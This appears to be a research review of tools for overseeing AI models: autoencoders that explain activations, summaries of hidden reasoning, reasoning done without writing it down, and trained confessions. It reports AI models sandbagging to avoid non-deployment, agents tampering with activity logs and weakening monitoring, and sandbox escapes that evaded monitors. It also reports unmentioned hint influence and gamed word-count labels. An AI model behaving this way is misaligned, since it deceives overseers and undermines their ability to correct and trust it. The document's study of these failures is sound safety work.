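True claims helped the reconstruction more than false ones, which gave a reason to expect more training to reduce confabulation. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

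Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a less favourable trend on three open models. They retrained NLAs with Anthropic's published recipe and had a separate language model check the claims in the explanations. The share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released:

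| Model under study | Judge picks the true continuation from ten, using only the explanation | Claims without support in the source | Share of the explanation these claims occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One example helps show how the explanations can be both very useful and very inaccurate. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives three different names as the real one, all invented. But it still conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, which may be all a judge needs to choose the right continuation.

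Lek and colleagues report correlations between FVE and confabulation of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. The "confabulation index" behind these figures gives equal weight to unsupported claims and to writing defects such as repetition or unfinished sentences, each measured relative to its level at the start of reinforcement learning. The share of unsupported claims was already high and rose by at most 11 percentage points. Writing defects roughly doubled or more, rising by 0.71–1.00 per explanation to around 1.5. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from worse writing. The correlations are also calculated across checkpoints of a single training run, where any quantity that climbs steadily will track the FVE. The finding that 76–93% of claims lacked support is stronger evidence than these correlations against reading the FVE as a measure of truth.

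### Changing the claims while the score stays high

A more direct test is to make the claims false and see whether the score falls. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. For the initial training stage, the researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions instead of its usual guesses. After reinforcement learning, the NLA trained this way reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one that started from the usual guesses. But a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal NLA. Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have supplied much of the information needed for reconstruction.

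Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took explanations from the released Qwen NLA and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, leaving the rest unchanged. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Rephrasing a whole explanation left the score largely intact, while masking its content words made the score collapse. The score seems to depend on the gist of the text. Dingeto also found that most of the specific facts were hardly present in the activation, so a verbaliser that includes such details must get them from somewhere else.

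Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand an explanation correctly. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in its explanations, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a person reading the text would mistake rewards for penalties and penalties for rewards.

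Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. These tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording or order, but they could miss a consistent swap of meanings, because a faithful French translation would preserve the swap. The reward experiment is better evidence on this point, since changing "rewarded" to "penalised" shifted the model's behaviour in the direction expected from the words' ordinary meanings.

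Such codes do appear in small experiments. Dingeto trained NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose content was known exactly, and in all five standard runs the pair came to rely on some false wording. A reconstructor trained separately from the pair largely ignored that wording but still responded to true claims. Comparing a pair's own reconstructor with an independent one is therefore a useful check that the FVE alone does not provide.

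### True information that earns no reward

A true explanation can also rule out possibilities without improving the score. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that has only two coordinates and is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Correctly describing the activation as horizontal rules out the last two, but the reconstructor must still output a single vector of length 1. If it guesses $(1,0)$, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess would have errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, and no other guess does better.

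In general, the smallest average error for an explanation $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $H$ is the activation, $u$ is the reconstructor's guess and $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with $z$. Only that average affects the result. In the example it is zero with or without the word "horizontal".

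Their remedy, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to work out what the noise was. Suppose the noisy copy, after rescaling, is at $(0.55, 0.5)$. This is about as close to $(0,1)$ as to the true activation $(1,0)$, and the word "horizontal" settles which of the two is right. The verbaliser's reward covers many levels of noise:

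$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\lVert\epsilon-\hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy copy, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" now raises the expected reward by about $\log 2$, or one bit, which is the amount of information in the statement.

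Compared with the researchers' own standard NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% on Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% on Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% on Apertus. Its explanations were about as useful overall for answering questions about the text and predicting the model's behaviour.

The four-direction example shows that true information can go unrewarded, but it doesn't explain why NLAs invent things. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward false wording if that wording helps to remove the noise. They also relied on automated judges and note differences in how they ran the models, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

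### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the text only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to reproduce it. They imagine an explanation with two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second, which is about what the activation does, could be false without lowering the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

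Denamganaï's experiments support this distinction. Monitors had to rank a true account of a conversation above several alternatives. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, monitors that read either the NLA text or the activation closed 58–74% of the gap between a shuffled-evidence baseline and a perfect ranking on Qwen. When the alternatives described the same conversation with one or two claims changed, a language-model judge reading the NLA text closed only 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge closed 92–100% when it read the transcript.

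An overseer usually already knows which conversation they are investigating and wants to know which of several similar accounts of it is right.

### Claims about the model's own processing

All the confabulation rates above come from comparing explanations with the text that the model had read. An overseer who has that text has little need for an NLA to summarise it, and would use one to learn what the model was doing internally. Claims about that cannot be checked against the text. Lek and colleagues' judge did not score such claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their findings cover only claims about the input. Nobody has measured how often NLAs are wrong about a model's thinking.

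Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers publish the error rate for checkable claims beside the FVE and treat it as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. Publishing the rate would be an improvement, but treating it as a minimum assumes that a verbaliser is no more accurate about the model's processing than about the text, which is plausible but untested. They also suggest putting claims about what an activation does in a separate field, marked as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. The rabbit test shows how such an experiment could work. Researchers would edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the claim implies.

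This kind of confirmation is hardest to get for the behaviour that auditors most want to detect. Researchers could trace the Russian replies to faulty training data and inspect it, but they may have no comparable record for a production model suspected of hiding an objective.

Denamganaï tested NLA explanations against a fact that can be checked, which is whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. Two open models answered the same multiple-choice questions with and without the hint to establish this. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activation) could pick out the cases where the hint had caused the answer, so the activation contained this information, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. This omission would often matter to an overseer deciding whether to trust the answer. The experiment covers only one kind of fact in two fairly small models, so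 larger NLAs may do better.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study to keep chosen information in a form that a probe can read. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, a probe separated an NLA's true claims from its false ones with a score of 0.96 after this training, compared with 0.82 without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe still scored 0.95 when an adversary had edited false explanations to get high reconstruction scores. But developers have to choose in advance what information to keep readable, so the method would not reveal a motive that nobody had thought to look for.

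### Anthropic's priorities and its use of these tools

In a 3 December update on interpretability priorities, Lindsey argues for pressing ahead with imperfect tools because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. Investigations of misbehaviour, such as cyberattacks on real systems, also often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

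By May, Anthropic had used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company called the risk of wrong explanations the method's most important limitation.

Cost also limits their use. The NLAs that Anthropic described in May generate about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation, so it is impractical to explain the activations at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone has to choose which parts to explain. An alarming explanation gives investigators something specific to check by other means. If none of the explanations is alarming, the model may still have been doing something wrong, either at a token that was not explained or in a way the explanations left out.

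## Summaries shown in place of a model's full reasoning

Only people with access to a model's internals can translate its activations into text. Most leading models also write a readable reasoning trace, but users of the main commercial models rarely get to see it. They receive a summary or an empty field instead, often with an encrypted copy of the trace that they cannot open, and providers bill them for the trace's full length. Only the provider can check the summary against the trace, because no one else has both.

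### What users receive

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, the text in the "thinking" blocks that precede Claude's answers is never the raw reasoning. It is a summary written by a different model, and no display setting returns the original. The model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary, so it cannot correct a mistake in it.

Claude Opus 4.7 and every later model return an empty thinking block unless the developer requests the summary. Customers pay for all the hidden reasoning either way, and on some models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, they cannot turn reasoning off. Asking one of the newer models to write out its internal reasoning in its answer may result in a refusal.

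Each thinking block also has a "signature" field containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the block back unchanged with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature so that the model can continue from its earlier thoughts. When Anthropic removes part of the reasoning for safety reasons, the response may include a block with encrypted content and no readable text. Like an error node in an attribution graph, this block shows where something is missing but not what it is.

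OpenAI similarly does not expose the raw reasoning of its reasoning models. It sends a summary only to developers who request one, and some of them must first verify their organisation. It also reports the exact number of reasoning tokens the model used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Developers who don't want OpenAI to store their conversations receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with later requests.

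Google began showing summaries in place of Gemini's full reasoning in May 2025. It has offered developers an optional summary, an encrypted "thought signature", and a count of thinking tokens, and it bills them for the full reasoning.

OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" In the summary, the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm, then decides to keep the answer clear and direct. The answer is one plain sentence. A reader cannot tell whether the model really considered this choice or the summariser made an ordinary lookup sound more thoughtful.

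The providers' built-in indications that information has been lost give very little detail. OpenAI puts its text in a field named "summary", while Anthropic's field is named "thinking" and its documentation explains that the contents are a summary. Anthropic also states that summarisation preserves the key ideas of the reasoning. That may well be true, but customers receive no score for judging whether it holds for a particular response.

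### The case for hiding the reasoning, and the audit problem

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising. That misuse probably includes distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, since detailed reasoning makes good training material. OpenAI does mention distillation, but as a reason for a narrower rule, under which its system drops earlier reasoning when a developer moves a conversation to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation.

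OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). It said it hid the model's raw reasoning from users for the sake of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to look for signs that a model was manipulating its user, and it expected the reasoning to be useful for this only if the model had not been trained to make it look acceptable. Reasoning without that training may contain things a company would not want customers to see, so OpenAI hid it from them.

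This is a reasonable argument for not showing raw reasoning to every user of a chatbot. It is a much weaker argument for withholding it from auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements, since a few such readers would put little pressure on the company to make the reasoning presentable. Protecting a competitive advantage is a more ordinary commercial motive, and a customer investigating a costly mistake has little reason to give it much weight.

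Some customers discovered this arrangement only when they looked for a record of the model's reasoning. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes inspecting the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves on the user's computer. The thinking block contained a 600-character signature and no text. McCanna warns that developers should know this before promising anyone an audit trail, because they can log the agent's inputs, outputs and actions but cannot reconstruct its reasoning from their own files.

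McCanna also wrote in June that getting the full reasoning required an enterprise agreement. A customer's agreement wouldn't help a person affected by the agent's decision, or an outside investigator, who has only the files.

The complaint is fair, though the log of actions is still very useful. If an agent deleted a customer's database, the log shows which command it ran and when. It doesn't show why, which often determines what the overseer should do next. An agent that misread an instruction may need a clearer one, while an agent that understood the instruction and ignored it may need to be taken out of service. The raw trace might not settle the question either, because written reasoning can misrepresent why the model acted, but it would give the investigator more evidence than a summary.

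### What the token count and the sealed copy reveal

The number of reasoning tokens a model used limits how much written reasoning its summary can have left out. If the model used 60 reasoning tokens and the summary has 50, there is little room for a hidden argument. If it used 20,000 and the summary has 200, the summary leaves out nearly all the text. An August 2026 comparison found that the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary.

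A summary one fifth as long as the reasoning may lose much less than four fifths of the information, because reasoning traces often repeat themselves. The summary could leave out three rechecks of the same sum without losing anything the reader needs, or it could leave out one sentence in which the model decided not to run a test because the test would probably fail. The length ratio is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether an omission is material.

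Counts are more useful for comparing similar tasks. Suppose the bank's loan system usually uses about 400 reasoning tokens on an application but 6,000 on one. The officer has good reason to look at that application again, though the count doesn't show what to look for. The comparison works only if the model and its settings stay the same, because developers can adjust how much these models reason.

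Customers also have to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens, because they don't have the full text and can't count the tokens themselves. OpenAI gives them an exact figure. With Claude, they can estimate the length of the reasoning by subtracting the visible answer from the billed output, but the estimate is rough because the bill can include other text that they see only in shortened form.

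The sealed copy of the reasoning gives a customer no evidence that the summary is accurate unless Anthropic decrypts it. Anthropic's server uses the signature to verify that Claude produced a thinking block, so a customer who archives the blocks could ask the company months later to decrypt one and compare it with the summary. This would work only if Anthropic still had the means to decrypt the block and agreed to do so.

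The sealed copy is also of limited use for experiments. An auditor might want to keep the model's reasoning fixed, change the evidence that came before it, and see whether the answer followed the reasoning or the evidence. Newer models from both companies prevent this. If a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, Anthropic's server may reject the request, while OpenAI's removes the reasoning that came after the edit and can report why. The auditor can still change the evidence and have the model reason again, but the new reasoning may differ in ways unrelated to the change.

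### Losses in summaries that people can check

Researchers can measure the loss directly when they have the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) did so for scientific papers in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models and compared the conclusions with those in the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways in which a summary could go further than its source:

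- **Dropping the group studied.** A finding about certain patients becomes a claim about patients in general, or about a treatment without any qualification.
- **Changing the tense.** "The drug reduced symptoms" describes what happened in one trial, while "the drug reduces symptoms" is a general claim about the drug.
- **Turning a finding into advice.** A report that a treatment worked becomes a recommendation to use it.

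Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

Models told to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked only for a summary. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that telling a summariser to be accurate has made its summaries more accurate.

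Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that human experts had written about the same medical articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio can sound larger than the difference in frequency. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, about 55% of the models' summaries would have.

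Removing "in men over 65" from a page of text would barely lower a score based on how much of the wording or topic survived. But the remaining sentence would make a claim about everyone, which the full record does not support. A summariser can therefore produce a confabulation just by leaving out a limit of scope.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians looked for statements that the note should have included but didn't, and for statements that the transcript did not support. They rated an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to the definition of a material omission.

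| | Omissions | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) |
| Rated major | 286 (17%) | 84 (44%) |
| Average number of major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The two percentages in the first row have different denominators, so the counts are a better guide. Unsupported statements were more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up over three quarters of the major errors. A reader who checked every sentence of a note against the transcript would catch the unsupported statements but could still miss most of the major errors, because an omission leaves no sentence to check.

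The same notes had a 3.45% omission rate and an average of 0.64 major omissions per note. The percentage sounds better, but the average is much more useful to a doctor deciding whether to reread the transcript. It doesn't mean that 64% of notes had a major omission, because some notes may have had more than one.

Where the accuracy instruction had failed, Asgari and colleagues reduced major errors by changing the prompts and workflow, having clinicians assess the results, and revising again. Their best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes this kind of software, so an independent replication would be useful. The researchers could see which errors each change removed or introduced, but a customer with a sealed trace cannot.

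### How far these findings apply to reasoning and agent logs

The error rates found in summaries of papers and in medical notes don't transfer directly to reasoning summaries. Providers use different summarisers from those tested, and on different kinds of text. A research abstract is already a careful summary, while a reasoning trace may run to thousands of words of false starts and reversals. Providers may also want their summarisers to leave out certain material, whereas a medical note-taker has no such reason to omit a symptom.

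Summaries of a model's reasoning probably lose the same kinds of information as summaries of clinical trials, which can drop an age limit or change the tense of a finding. A coding model might write that a fix worked on the one file it tried, and the summary might report that the fix worked. The model might call an explanation its best guess, and the summary might present it as the conclusion. These errors would matter to an engineer deciding whether to release the code. Summaries are also likely to omit ideas the model abandoned. A good summary of an argument can leave them out, but an overseer may want to know that the model considered deleting the failing test before it chose to repair the code.

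An *agent*, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, leaves a log that an outsider can often read in full. Several recent Claude models also write a short update before some actions, describing what they just found and what they will do next. Anthropic gives developers a summary of each update, normally a sentence or two. If the developer chooses to see summaries of everything, the updates look the same as summarised reasoning, so the reader cannot tell which passages the model wrote for them.

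Part of each update is easy to check against the log. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that it has confirmed a fault in how a program renews an expired login token and is editing a file to fix it. An engineer can open the file to check for the edit, and search the log for an earlier step that tested the fault. If there isn't one, either "confirmed" was too strong or the model reached its conclusion just by reading the code.

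Omissions are harder to catch because the model can skip any update. It writes fewer updates in long chains of actions and at higher effort settings, so the longest and most complicated jobs may have the least commentary. If a response stops partway through, the last update may be a fixed sentence saying that this part was interrupted. This is a good flag because it appears only when something is missing and shows the reader where.

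Researchers could study agent logs the way Asgari and colleagues studied consultations. They would take complete logs from open models, have a summariser shorten them, and ask engineers which omissions would have changed a decision to accept the work. Open models also show their full reasoning, so the same study could cover reasoning summaries. It would show which details are most at risk of being left out, but not the error rate of a commercial provider's own summariser.

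### Working that the model never writes down

Even a perfect summary can only describe reasoning that the model wrote. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has been measuring how much models can do without writing anything. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), examines whether monitors can catch AI agents doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

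One test used mathematics problems that the model had to solve without written working. The researchers graded the problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take up to about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

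A separate estimate from September is broadly consistent with this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15–40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra's probable range already includes 30 minutes.

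This ability seems to grow as language models improve in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, but describe their own measures as imperfect proxies.

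The finding makes the token count a less reliable limit on how much a summary has left out. A short trace used to be fairly good evidence that the problem was easy or that the model hadn't thought much about it. It may now mean that the model solved a hard problem internally and wrote down only the result. A summary could then cover the whole trace accurately and still leave out the reasoning an overseer needed. A longer summary wouldn't help, because the summariser has only the trace to work from.

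Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI's researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, so the test doesn't show how often they do it in ordinary use.

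An overseer who cannot see the reasoning has to rely on the record of actions, as a reader of McCanna's log would. In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

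That figure excludes the 64% of the model's runs in which it refused, and the researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure does not estimate how often the released model would escape. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

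Written reasoning can still contain information an overseer needs. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. A summariser might omit such a remark as an aside, although it affects how well the test results predict the model's behaviour in normal use. OpenAI has also reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. The reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so OpenAI's staff could read about the attempts in the trace. A customer whose agent did the same would have the action log, but would see the reasoning only if the summariser had kept it.

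## Models that report their own omissions and shortcuts

A customer who receives only a summary of a model's reasoning can still ask the model whether its explanation left anything out. The reply would be a flag based on the model's own judgment, and getting it takes almost no effort. It is useful only if the model can detect what it omitted and reports it. Experiments suggest that models often don't mention gaps they can identify when asked directly.

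### Influences that go unmentioned

In April 2025, Anthropic reported a test of whether reasoning models mention what influenced their answers. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. Some hints were right and others were deliberately wrong. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers never asked the models whether anything was missing, so these figures measure how often the models mentioned a hint unprompted, not whether they could have reported it if asked.

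Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 newer reasoning models with public weights, using the same six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a trace can contain the word "hint" without admitting that the hint mattered. But the gap is large, and it matters to customers who cannot see the trace. Results also vary with the choice of judge. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases.

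Models may also be selective about which influences they mention. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When a model doesn't mention a helpful hint, an overseer who doesn't know about the hint may conclude that the model can solve such problems unaided.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect hint tests to become uninformative as models stop following planted hints. They quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. Their expectation may have been premature. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but they still follow them, as do recent models from OpenAI and Google.

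A more basic objection is that failing to mention a hint doesn't make an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint may simply be one of the things that any readable explanation has to leave out. If so, the model should mention it in some attempts and not in others. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the $n$ that switched to the hinted answer, of which $c$ mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ responses drawn from these mentions the hint is

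$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. If 2 out of 10 responses mention the hint, one response has a 20% chance of including it and five have a 78% chance.

This probability reached about 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses when the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, but it stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra responses made little difference. The objection therefore holds for some hints and some models. An auditor could use the same method, sampling many explanations and looking for influences that appear in only a few. However, each explanation describes its own run, so one that mentions the hint is only indirect evidence about the run under investigation.

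### Gaps that a model reports only when asked

Hint tests don't show whether the model could have reported the hint. Huang and colleagues designed a scenario that comes closer to showing this, and *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes and extends it. A model reads the log of an agent that ran a narrow database query and then a broader one, whose results never arrived. The user asks a question that only the broader query can answer. The right reply is that the answer isn't available yet.

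GPT-5.5 answered from the narrow results in all 200 reports and never gave that reply. It mentioned the missing data as a caveat in 41% of them. Adding "Be honest in your response" raised that share to 98%, but the model still never declined to answer. When the researchers asked directly whether any query had left data missing, it identified the gap in every log they tested. The model could detect the gap, but it may not have checked for one while writing its report.

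Rocchia had GPT-5.6 Sol attach a structured record to its answer, with a section for reporting such gaps. In that section, the model had to either list what remained unresolved or declare that nothing did. Rocchia tested this on 100 logs with missing results and 100 matching logs in which the results had arrived.

| Content of the record | Results missing | Results arrived |
|---|---|---|
| States that the results never came back | 29% | 0% |
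| Declares that nothing remains open | 71% | 99% |

A model's report of a gap was therefore good evidence that the gap was real, but its claim that nothing remained open was very weak evidence that there was no gap. An overseer who initially put the chance of a gap at 50% should lower it only to 42% after reading that claim.

The record also revealed nothing that the answer had left out. In a second run, 70 answers omitted the gap, and none of their records stated it. The 30 records that did state it all accompanied answers that already mentioned it. Rocchia tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting, with a record format he had written for his own tool. When he checked answers by hand, he disagreed with the automatic judge about which had properly declined, but agreed with it in 46 of 48 cases about whether an answer mentioned the gap at all. If the finding holds for other models,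 adding a "limitations" box to an explanation would do little, because a model that overlooks a gap in its answer will usually overlook it in the box too.

### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to write a separate report on their own conduct, called a *confession*. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning and adds new results. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting the report. In it, the model lists the objectives its answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and lists any uncertainties or conflicts it faced. Another model judges the report and rewards it for honesty alone. The report does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

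A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues think honest confessions will usually earn more reward. If a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of being accepted, training will favour the cheat. But if a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, while an honest admission would convince it 90% of the time because the model can point to the offending line of code, training will favour admitting the cheat. The confession judge can be quite poor as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

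OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences contained set numbers of words, and it learned to label sentences with the required number whatever their real length. In a letter from a chef trying tennis, one sentence labelled "(12)" has 20 words in the published version. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these violations in the answers. The same weak model also judged the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model stated that it had failed to meet the word counts.

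A confession can fail by missing a real fault or by admitting to one that did not occur. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the rate of missed admissions in the original tests as low. Barak and colleagues ran a further comparison on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to report only that it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, it mostly denied the fault or didn't mention it, and training made little difference. The improvement need not mean the model became more honest, because more thorough reports would also catch more faults.

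On one test, the trained model appeared to get worse. The model had been warned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Its confessions admitted that the answers were wrong but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. But the motive matters most to an overseer, because without it the model seems to lack an ability that it was hiding.

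Models were also more likely to miss a fault caused by confusion than an intentional one. Suppose the bank's loan system mistakes an applicant's gross income for net income. It will compute the wrong figure, check it against the same mistaken reading and sincerely report that it followed the instructions, so its confession would not reveal the error. Training may not correct such errors, because the confession judge works without a list of correct answers and could make the same mistake. OpenAI sees not needing such a list as an advantage, because it could then include confessions in all of its reinforcement learning, not just in special safety exercises.

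Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession may answer the questions in its format but miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A reasoning trace is more likely to reveal those problems. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. However, confessions also work for models that write no reasoning.

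Other groups have trained self-reports in different ways. *Split Personality Training* puts an honest "personality" in a small set of added weights that are switched off while the model writes its ordinary answers. Training the personality therefore cannot change those answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that most of the wrong reports from trained models named a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. An auditor could waste time looking for the faults described in these confabulated confessions.

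### Admissions that vary between training runs

A model that admits its failures may stop doing so after further training, even if its accuracy hardly changes. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. Each run started with a model that already admitted many of its failures, then rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 finished models solved 34–49% of the puzzles and admitted 26–90% of their failures.

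Very small differences in training could produce this spread. In one comparison, Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and data order fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch, which alters rounding errors. Across six settings, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

They also looked for where admissions failed. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made the model admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make admissions more consistent. At least in this format, evidence of failure seems to have mattered less than whether the model began a report. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that admitted nothing had recognised its error.

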